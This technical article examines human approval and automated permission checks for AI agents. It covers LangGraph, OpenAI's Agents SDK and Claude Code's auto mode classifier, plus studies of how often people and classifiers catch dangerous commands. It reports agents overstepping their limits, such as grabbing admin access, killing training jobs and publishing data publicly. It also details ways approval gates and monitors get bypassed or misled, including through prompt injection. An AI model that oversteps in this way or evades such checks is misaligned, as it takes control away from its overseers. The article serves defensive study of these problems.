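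Now suppose the courier has not yet delivered the two remaining monitors, and the database shows $600 due. It seems safer to cancel the approval and ask again than to lower the refund to $600, because the reviewer agreed to $900 for three missing monitors and might prefer to wait a day if they knew the courier had traced the other two. To detect such changes, the application has to store the exact arguments with the approval (the order, the amount and the account that receives the money), along with a version number for the order as the reviewer saw it. If anything differs when the run resumes, the request goes back to a person. Comparing the arguments also stops the agent from using an approval for a $900 refund to the customer's card to send the money to a different card.

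Approvals should also expire, because some relevant facts never reach the order database. The courier may know where a parcel is long before the shop does. If 1% of open orders change each hour, independently of how long they have been open, the chance that an order changes during a 16-hour wait is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%,$$

compared with 1% for a one-hour wait. The 1% is only an assumption for illustration. The clock should start when the application reads the order for the reviewer and stop when the tool runs, since an approved run can sit in a queue. Expiry makes stale approvals rarer, and the fresh check has to catch the others.

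### Choosing which calls to pause

A company that requires approval for every tool call will overload its reviewers, who may then stop paying attention. Holloran suggests sorting actions by how bad a mistake would be. Drafting an email needs no approval, sending one to a new recipient might need it, and moving money or deleting data always does. A busy company would probably relax the last rule for small refunds. OpenAI's `needsApproval` accepts a function that inspects the tool call's arguments, and LangChain's component has an equivalent called `when`.

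These functions are easy to get wrong. One of LangChain's examples pauses any database command that does not begin with "SELECT", the keyword for reading data. But a command can begin with "SELECT" and then delete a table, and some databases would run both parts. Another example pauses when an agent writes to a file outside the folder `/workspace/`, but it checks only the start of the path, so `/workspace/../settings` passes even though it leads out of the folder.

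When a run resumes, LangChain calls the `when` function again. If it returns false, the tool runs and the harness discards the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop holds refunds for approval once the day's total passes €5,000. At 17:00 the total is €5,400, so a €200 refund waits, and a reviewer rejects it at nine the next morning. By then the day's total has reset to zero, so the function returns false and the agent pays the refund despite the rejection.

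A rule that checks only the call's arguments avoids this, but it misses a large refund split into smaller ones. A rule that checks the total refunded for one order catches this, and it is also fairly safe to run again because that total normally only rises.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, approvals cover agents that input and output guardrails do not. If a triage agent hands the conversation to a refund agent, or a manager agent uses the refund agent as a tool, a pending refund appears among the outer run's interruptions. The application then resumes that run with the original top-level agent. When the refund agent is used as a tool, developers can require approval for the call to that agent, for the refund tool inside it, or for both. The requirement belongs on the refund tool, because a reviewer who approves only the call to the agent does so before it has chosen an order or an amount.

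### If nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for human approval. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a paused run is stored data, which the application can resume even a year later unless something prevents it. If the run is paused before a transaction, the money stays safe in both cases, but the customer receives no update.

The application needs its own timer. It could remind the reviewer after an hour, pass the request to someone else after four, and reject it after a day with a message telling the model that no one has reviewed the refund. A rejection without this explanation might lead the agent to tell the customer that the shop has refused the claim. LangChain's default rejection message also tells the model not to retry the call unless the user asks.

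Rejecting requests by default suits payments and deletions, but refusing to act can also do harm. If an agent asks to stop a parcel going to the wrong address, approval is useless once the courier has collected the parcel. The shop might let the agent hold such parcels without approval, since staff can easily release them later.

### What the reviewer sees

The model can attach a friendly explanation to its request, such as "I'm refunding the customer because the item arrived damaged". Holloran advises against relying on this explanation because it comes from the same model whose action the reviewer is checking. If an attacker has planted instructions in the order's notes, a false explanation may be as convincing as a true one.

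Holloran instead proposes showing the tool's name, its actual arguments and a line describing the effect, which ordinary code calculates from the database. In his example, the line begins "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". Raw arguments alone would be less useful because if the agent typed order 4471 instead of 4417, the number would look normal, whereas the wrong customer name and product would reveal the mistake.

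For the monitors, the screen should show what is still due, earlier refunds and the time of the last look-up, and it should reload this information when the reviewer opens it. It is also useful to show the customer's own message. The model's explanation can stay, labelled as unverified, because it may help the reviewer notice that the model has misunderstood the request.

The vendors' samples show much less than this. Microsoft's C# example prints only the function's name, although the arguments are available to it. OpenAI's order-cancellation example prints the tool's name and approves the call on the next line. Both are short demonstrations, but a developer who copies them will show the reviewer almost nothing or, with OpenAI's, skip human review entirely. When an agent operates a computer, a single approval in OpenAI's SDK can cover several actions, such as moving the mouse and clicking,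 so the approval screen has to list them all.

### Approval and authorization

A person can agree to an action without being authorized to carry it out, and clicking "Approve" does not give them that authority. Holloran gives the example of a support worker who approves a $5,000 refund that they could not have issued by hand. The refund tool normally pays with the shop's own credentials, so the payment goes through no matter who clicked. Unless the system also checks the approver's permissions, the worker can use the agent to issue refunds that the company never authorized them to make.

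One of Google's sample tools, for example, tells the user that reimbursements above $1,000 need a manager's approval. After a positive reply, it reports that a manager has approved the payment, but the code never checks who replied. In a shop's chat window, the user is the customer, who could approve their own refund. A customer's confirmation is useful for checking details such as whether the agent has the right order, but not for deciding whether the shop owes the money.

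The application should therefore identify the reviewer by their login, check that this person may approve a refund of this size, and save their name and the time with the decision. Holloran recommends checking permissions again when the tool runs, because someone's role may have changed while the request sat in a queue. The agent's own limits still apply after approval, so if the company has barred the agent from refunding business customers, a reviewer's approval should not allow it to make such a refund.

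For companies that already have a separate system for authorizing payments, LangChain recommends that one node submit the refund to that system and save its reference number, and that a second node pause the run. The graph treats the message that resumes the run only as a sign that someone has come back to it. It then uses the reference number to check the refund's status in the payment system, and pauses again if the refund is still pending. Someone who learned the thread ID and sent a forged "approved" could resume the run, but the payment system would still not release the money.

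## Permission rules and model-based approval in the Claude Agent SDK

In LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, developers mark individual tools for approval. The Claude Agent SDK, which runs on the same harness as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, instead puts every tool call through a fixed sequence of checks. A person reviews the call only if no earlier check has settled it, and in one mode a second model reviews it instead.

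Suppose the online shop has another agent that maintains its website. The agent edits page templates, runs tests and uploads its changes to the shared code repository with the shell command `git push origin main`. The shop's servers publish whatever arrives on the main branch, so this command changes what customers see.

### One shell command, six steps

Anthropic's documentation, as it stood on 24 November 2026, gives this order:

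| Step | What can happen to `git push origin main` |
|---|---|
| 1. Hooks | The application's own function blocks the command or passes it on |
| 2. Deny rules | A rule against the command blocks it, even if a hook approved it |
| 3. Ask rules | A rule that requires confirmation sends it straight to the callback in step 6 |
| 4. Permission mode | The mode approves it, sends it to a classifier or passes it on |
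| 5. Allow rules | A rule that permits the command, or all shell commands, approves it |
| 6. `canUseTool` callback | The application decides, usually by asking a person |

Several details of the sequence require a minimum version of Claude Code, so an application on an older release may behave differently.

A hook is a function that the harness runs before a tool call, much like a callback in Google's kit. Even if the hook wrongly approves the push, the deny and ask rules still apply. But if the hook itself is supposed to block an action and it crashes, the action runs unless the developer has set `onFailure` to `"block"`, an option that Anthropic (2026) added on 3 November.

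Deny rules apply in every mode, but a small mistake in writing one can make it ineffective. `Write(path)`, for example, matches no calls, because rules for all file-writing tools must take the form `Edit(path)`. An ask rule on `git push` covers only commands that begin with those words. Anthropic suggests using a hook when a check has to read the whole command.

The callback receives the tool's name and arguments. It can allow the call, deny it with a message to the model, or change the arguments and then allow it. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the model receives no notice of the change. If a reviewer cuts an €80 refund to €50, the support agent may still promise the customer €80, unless the refund tool's result includes the amount. The callback can wait as long as the program keeps running. For an overnight wait, a hook has to return the decision `defer`, which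 saves the session and lets the program exit.

### How an allow rule can switch off the callback

Suppose the shop wants an employee to approve every push, so a developer writes a callback that shows the employee the command. The `allowed_tools` list approves the listed tools in advance, but the agent can also use unlisted ones. If the developer mistakes it for a list of the only tools the agent may use and adds `Bash`, the shell tool, step 5 approves the push and the callback never runs. An ordinary test may not reveal this, because the command succeeds without an error. Listing the refund tool would likewise disable a callback that holds refunds above €50.

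The TypeScript version of the SDK only prints a warning when the list contains a bare tool name such as `Bash`. The warning doesn't cover allow rules in settings files, so a rule a colleague added there can bypass the callback unnoticed. A narrower entry such as `Bash(ls *)`, which covers only commands that list files, leaves the callback in place for other commands that need approval. The shop could also use an ask rule for pushes, since ask rules come before allow rules, or move the check into a hook.

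Reviewers can also create allow rules. If the application offers an "always" button, clicking it can save a rule to a settings file, so later sessions skip the approval prompt for matching calls. The comparable option in OpenAI's SDK lasts for only one run.

### The permission modes

The permission mode determines what happens to calls that no hook, deny rule or ask rule has settled. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, and Claude Code's menus label the `default` mode "Manual".

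| Mode | What runs without approval | A push that matches no rule |
|---|---|---|
| `default` | Reads | Goes to the callback |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working directory | Goes to the callback |
| `plan` | Reads, and exploratory commands if a classifier approves them | Goes to the classifier if auto mode is available |
| `auto` | Reads, edits in the working directory and whatever the classifier allows | Goes to the classifier |
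| `dontAsk` | Reads and calls that a rule or hook approves | The harness denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Runs |

Despite its name, the `acceptEdits` mode also approves `rm`, the command that deletes files, within the working directory. In `plan` mode, the agent explores and proposes changes, and the application has to approve edits to source files. `dontAsk` suits an unattended agent with a short list of permitted calls, since nobody is there to answer an approval prompt.

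The `bypassPermissions` mode approves calls even to tools not listed in `allowed_tools`, so combining it with `allowed_tools=["Read"]` does not restrict the agent to reading. Hooks, deny rules and ask rules still apply, but any subagent (an agent that the main one starts for part of the task) inherits the mode. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments.

### Auto mode's three tiers

In auto mode, a classifier decides approval requests instead of a person. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team customers and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic meant it for users who had stopped reading approval requests or had turned them off.

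Anthropic divides actions into three tiers. The lowest tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and calls that the user's rules permit. The middle tier contains edits to files inside the project, which run without a check because developers can review them later through version control. The top tier contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, and only these actions go to the classifier. If the website agent opens a template, edits it and pushes the result, the classifier checks only the push.

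Exempting edits is harder to justify if the working directory contains files outside version control. A shop that keeps an unversioned price list there should protect it with a deny or ask rule.

Allow rules also reduce what the classifier checks. When auto mode starts, the harness suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every shell command or every Python script. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, and commands that match them skip the classifier. A company can set `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to suspend those rules as well, which adds a short wait for each command.

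### A fast filter and a slower second look

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. Most actions pass at this stage. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same prompt, but with a final instruction to reason before deciding. The provider can reuse almost all of its earlier processing of the prompt, so the second stage takes less computation than a fresh call would.

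The prompt combines Anthropic's fixed instructions with rules that a company can edit. The rules are ordinary prose, and Anthropic gives them an order of precedence:

1. `hard_deny` rules block an action whatever the user has requested.
2. `soft_deny` rules block it unless something below overrides them.
3. `allow` rules make exceptions to the soft blocks.
4. A user's direct request for the exact action also overrides a soft block.

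A request to "force-push this branch" authorizes overwriting the repository's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A developer's personal `allow` entry can override the company's `soft_deny` entry, so a firm ban belongs in the ordinary deny rules, which act before the classifier. Companies also need to include `"$defaults"` when they add rules to a list. Otherwise, a single new `hard_deny` rule replaces the built-in rule against sending data to outsiders.

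The built-in rules change often. In March, Anthropic's list of blocked actions included pushing directly to the main branch. By September, the documented rules allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository except those named as deployment targets, such as `production`. The content still had to pass other checks, such as one for secrets. The shop's push to `main` would therefore usually go ahead, even though it publishes the website. If the shop wants a person to approve each publication, it has to add an ask rule.

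### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because they might contain arguments for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had approved it earlier. It also withholds tool results, because an attacker can plant instructions in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent receives them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

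In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier perform worse on a set of overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate but made it block actions that users had plainly requested.

With this design, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. Developers can now supply some of the missing information through a hook that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the classifier, such as the name of the job's owner. The classifier treats the note as coming from the application.

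For companies building on the SDK, the classifier's reliance on user messages may matter more. The user of Claude Code is normally a developer with authority over the project, but the user of the shop's support agent is a customer. The classifier would therefore presumably treat a dishonest refund request as authorization, a weakness it would share with OpenAI's prompt-injection check.

Subagents raise a similar problem, since a subagent's "user" is the main agent. The classifier checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

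### After a block

A blocked agent can try something safer, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and returns to manual approval. Approving the pending action turns auto mode back on. Users can't change either limit, and any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks.

An agent that needs a company server the classifier doesn't recognize may hit the same block repeatedly. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. If the classifier instead blocked 0.4% of harmless calls independently, the chance of it blocking three harmless calls in a row would be about one in 16 million (0.004³).

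The limits offer less protection in unattended runs. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached a limit. But the September documentation says that when a run has no way to ask a person, the action stays blocked and the agent continues. A company that wants repeated blocks to end such a run should build that into its application.

Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. On 6 November, Anthropic changed how calls are checked in some installations that turn off telemetry or route requests through their own gateway. If Anthropic's server can't check a call in these installations, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call instead of falling back on its built-in classifier.

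### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. It used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The other two sets contained 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
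| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets through about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because blocking one harmless call in 12 would make the agent tiresome to use.

The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses among 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, even if the 52 are a fair sample of dangerous actions. The 5.7% figure has a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it describes artificial leaks and may not apply to real ones.

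Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier catches about eight of the 10 and blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls, so about one block in six stops something dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine but block roughly 850 harmless calls. The miss rate is uncertain, but this only moves the number caught within a range of about seven to nine. The assumed number of dangerous calls affects users more. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be justified, and users might come to see the blocks as noise.

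Anthropic calls 17% a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action. Its later experiment with 1,053 paid testers compared the classifier with people under less ideal conditions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
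- In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Asked to provide read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

Each could have done serious damage, so the report is useful evidence that the classifier stops real mistakes. But Anthropic selected the cases and doesn't say how many comparable actions the classifier allowed.

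### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Both tests come from the same August 2026 announcement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

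Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on held-out attacks is more informative. If the miss rate on the held-out attacks also started at 12%, it would have ended near 8%. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks Apollo used or whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless work. It also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

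Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in a test commissioned by Anthropic. It used software available on 17 July and attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The models themselves probably account for most of the protection. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, too few to tell whether the classifier made any difference.

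Zero successes also doesn't rule out a real risk. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the ten repeats of each scenario are very similar, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the result. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) says that later in August, Rehberger reported successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. These samples are too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that some kinds of attack can succeed.

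### Why an independent test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 prompts. These cover four kinds of DevOps (software operations and maintenance) work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves some doubt about which objects the agent may touch, how many it may affect or how risky the change is.

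The test produced 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an account of the paper, reports that Claude Opus judged the actions, with human verification, and gives the counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 27 | 115 |
| Authorized actions | 22 | 89 |

The miss rate is therefore 115 out of 142, or 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.8% to 87.4%.

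Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because Ji and colleagues measured the whole permission system, including 93 edits to project files that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones, so including the edits explains only about 11 points of the gap.

The choice of cases probably explains most of the rest. A person had already recognized each of Anthropic's 52 actions as a problem. The benchmark places permitted and forbidden targets close together, and a busy developer might have accepted some of the forbidden actions. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorized actions it evaluated, compared with 0.4% of harmless calls in Anthropic's traffic. This suggests that the cases were hard to judge in both directions and that the classifier was not simply too lenient.

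Ji and colleagues point out that the two miss rates can both be right because they describe different workloads. A company's own rate would depend on its mix of dangerous actions. If a fifth of them resembled the benchmark's and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's rules and its underlying model, so the April figure may no longer hold. That figure is still a good reason to name the exact branch or job in a request, and to test auto mode on the company's own ambiguous cases.

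### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable feature called Auto-review. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), it reviews operations that need permissions beyond the sandbox, such as network access. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, receives shell commands whether or not they run in a sandbox, unless a rule has already settled the call or the command only reads data.

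The reviewers also receive different information. The Codex reviewer gets the user's and agent's messages, earlier commands and the proposed action. It can also open relevant files, such as a test script the agent wants to run. This extra context should help it catch cases where the agent has misunderstood what a command does. But it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's justifications, which Anthropic deliberately removes from its reviewer's input.

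In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. The reviewer therefore appears to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is stronger evidence that a reviewer helps than the test provides for auto mode, where there were almost no successful attacks to prevent.

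The test can't show which reviewer is better, because the models behind them differed so much in their own resistance to attack. It also used a custom browser connection without either company's built-in browser safeguards. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared.

Applications built with the OpenAI Agents SDK do not inherit Auto-review. A team that wants this feature would have to write its own version, which would send each approval request to a model instead of a person, and measure that model's error rates itself. The Claude Agent SDK, by contrast, includes auto mode as a setting.

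### The default for enterprise customers

Auto mode is off by default in the Claude Agent SDK. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026, applications on version 2.1.302 or later start in `default` mode unless the developer or a settings file specifies another mode.

The default approval mode for employees using Claude Code on an Enterprise plan is less clear. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August but left it optional for Enterprise customers. It planned to switch them within about a month, but the documentation of 23 September still listed manual approval as their default. On 22 October, Anthropic wrote that Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organizations, but it gave no new date.

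As of December 2026, it therefore seems safest to assume that an Enterprise customer's sessions could start in either mode. An administrator can fix the starting mode with `defaultMode` in the company's managed settings, or disable auto mode with `disableAutoMode`.

Companies that use auto mode every day also use other safeguards. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands with deny rules (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand.

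## An experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands

An approval step works only if the reviewer refuses bad calls. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people refuse them when a coding agent asks permission to run commands. It compared 1,053 paid testers with the auto mode classifier.

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

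The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
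| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points in this setting, and that person has to answer every prompt in the session.

The gain is small partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

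A person who reviews only the commands the classifier has blocked could make things worse. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and testers who gave the blocked commands the same attention would have approved 800 of the 937. Reviewers would presumably look harder if they knew the classifier had blocked a command, but the experiment didn't test this.

The article leaves out two figures that would help in judging the 89%. The first is the number of different dangerous commands the study used. If there were only a handful, one or two could account for most of the classifier's misses, and the result would be weak evidence about other commands. The second is the number of harmless commands either side blocked during these sessions, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command.

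### Attention over a session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random or how many testers were in each group. People who reach their fiftieth prompt before the planted command may simply click quickly.

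Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or they may not have recognized the danger. If they didn't recognize it, cutting the number of prompts would help much less than the fall from 17% to 5% suggests.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

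In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written their own rule allowing shell commands, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

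The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic reads it that way and may be right. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. Users refuse 300 of the 10,000, mostly for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. The approval rate is about 97% whether those 300 include all ten dangerous commands or only one.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. But they can reject a safe plan because they disagree with its design. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 39% and 3% is due to inattention and how much is due to the difference between the two questions.

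Asking people directly gives better evidence that attention declines. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

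The same survey suggests that people choose somewhat sensibly which requests to check closely. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool.

Some users who give up on approval prompts end up with damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. The study covers only reports of damage, so it can't show how often sessions without prompts go wrong.

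### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the sessions for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions, it found an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database.

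Users chose their own mode, so Anthropic's comparison can't establish its conclusion that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. Those who stayed with manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 20 in each contain serious harm, all of which the pipeline flags. If it flags 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful. The flagging could also hide a larger benefit from auto mode. Readers can't tell which without the number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged.

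### From testers to a finance officer

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the article that reports the experiment also announces auto mode as the default, which is a reason to want a replication. Still, the 75-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The more serious doubts are about what the testers were doing.

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer who approves a destructive command in someone else's test environment loses nothing and may reasonably assume the environment is disposable, but might be more careful with their own company's database. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers somewhat more careful, and a working developer may be under more pressure to finish.

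The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. The classifier missed far more in the test by Ji and colleagues, which used ambiguous requests. People might do no better on ambiguous requests, but Anthropic's experiment didn't include any.

A finance officer at the online shop who reviews six refunds a day, all above €500, works under different conditions from the testers. Perhaps one in 20 of those refunds is wrong. The screen shows the customer, the price paid and any earlier refunds, and the officer has to answer for mistakes. The testers saw many prompts and one bad command, and had little reason to care. Anthropic varied none of these conditions except the number of earlier prompts, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of what share of wrong refunds the officer would catch, though that doesn't mean the officer would do well.

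### Studies of people supervising agents

The closest independent evidence on that kind of decision comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The preregistered study had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Yan compared three designs:

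| Who decides | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model clears some actions, the person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who approved or blocked every action themselves blocked about two-thirds of the unrequested purchases. They did worst on a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 approved. Many users would probably welcome that call, so counting it as a miss is debatable. Excluding it raises the blocking rate from about 60% to 68%.

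The second row counts against the idea that people pay better attention when they get fewer prompts. The model cleared eight harmless actions and sent all seven unrequested ones to the person, so participants saw far fewer harmless actions but still blocked no more of the unrequested ones. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with several hundred.

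Standing rules did worst because participants usually put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so its comparison with the other groups is slightly less reliable.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but more than a third of the actions they saw were bad, and each action came with a plain-language description. Real agents probably take bad actions far less often, and people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors.

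*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that give no outward sign. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a requirement, and participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They resolved 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

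Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents showed no relationship to the share of defects resolved.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for how difficult the tasks were. If the effect holds up, approving one good refund may be enough to undo the caution that a bad one produced.

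Researchers described much the same problem long before AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper without a new experiment, starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and follows events less closely, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. Later research described automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less.

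Research on security warnings has had similar results. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid limited attention to Android permission requests and often didn't understand them. They also cite findings that people paid less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Other studies found that how a warning is presented changes how people respond. An agent's requests are harder to judge than a phone's, because the reviewer must decide both whether a command is safe and whether it belongs to the task.

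### Where "one in three" comes from

The claim that people miss about a third of dangerous agent commands comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game's developer reported the results in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The data cover about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Real threats are much rarer, as the developer acknowledges. The players were also self-selected, and some may have played many times.

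The reported miss rate of one threat in three is a little uncertain. The post equates it with a mean accuracy of 66.3%, but accuracy would normally also count safe commands that players wrongly blocked. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, 23.8% of lasting changes to the system, 33.4% of attempts to send out data or run untrusted code, and 35.0% of attempts to read data such as stored passwords. Unless the first two groups were very small, the miss rate over all threats was below a third.

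The comparisons between commands are more useful than the average. Players seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although in the game it ran a project script that sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included the script's contents. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which usually just clears old build files, 45% of the time.

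The game's miss rate of one in three describes people looking for frequent threats in a short game, while Anthropic's 86% describes people doing other work who met one threat in a session. Neither figure is therefore a general human miss rate.

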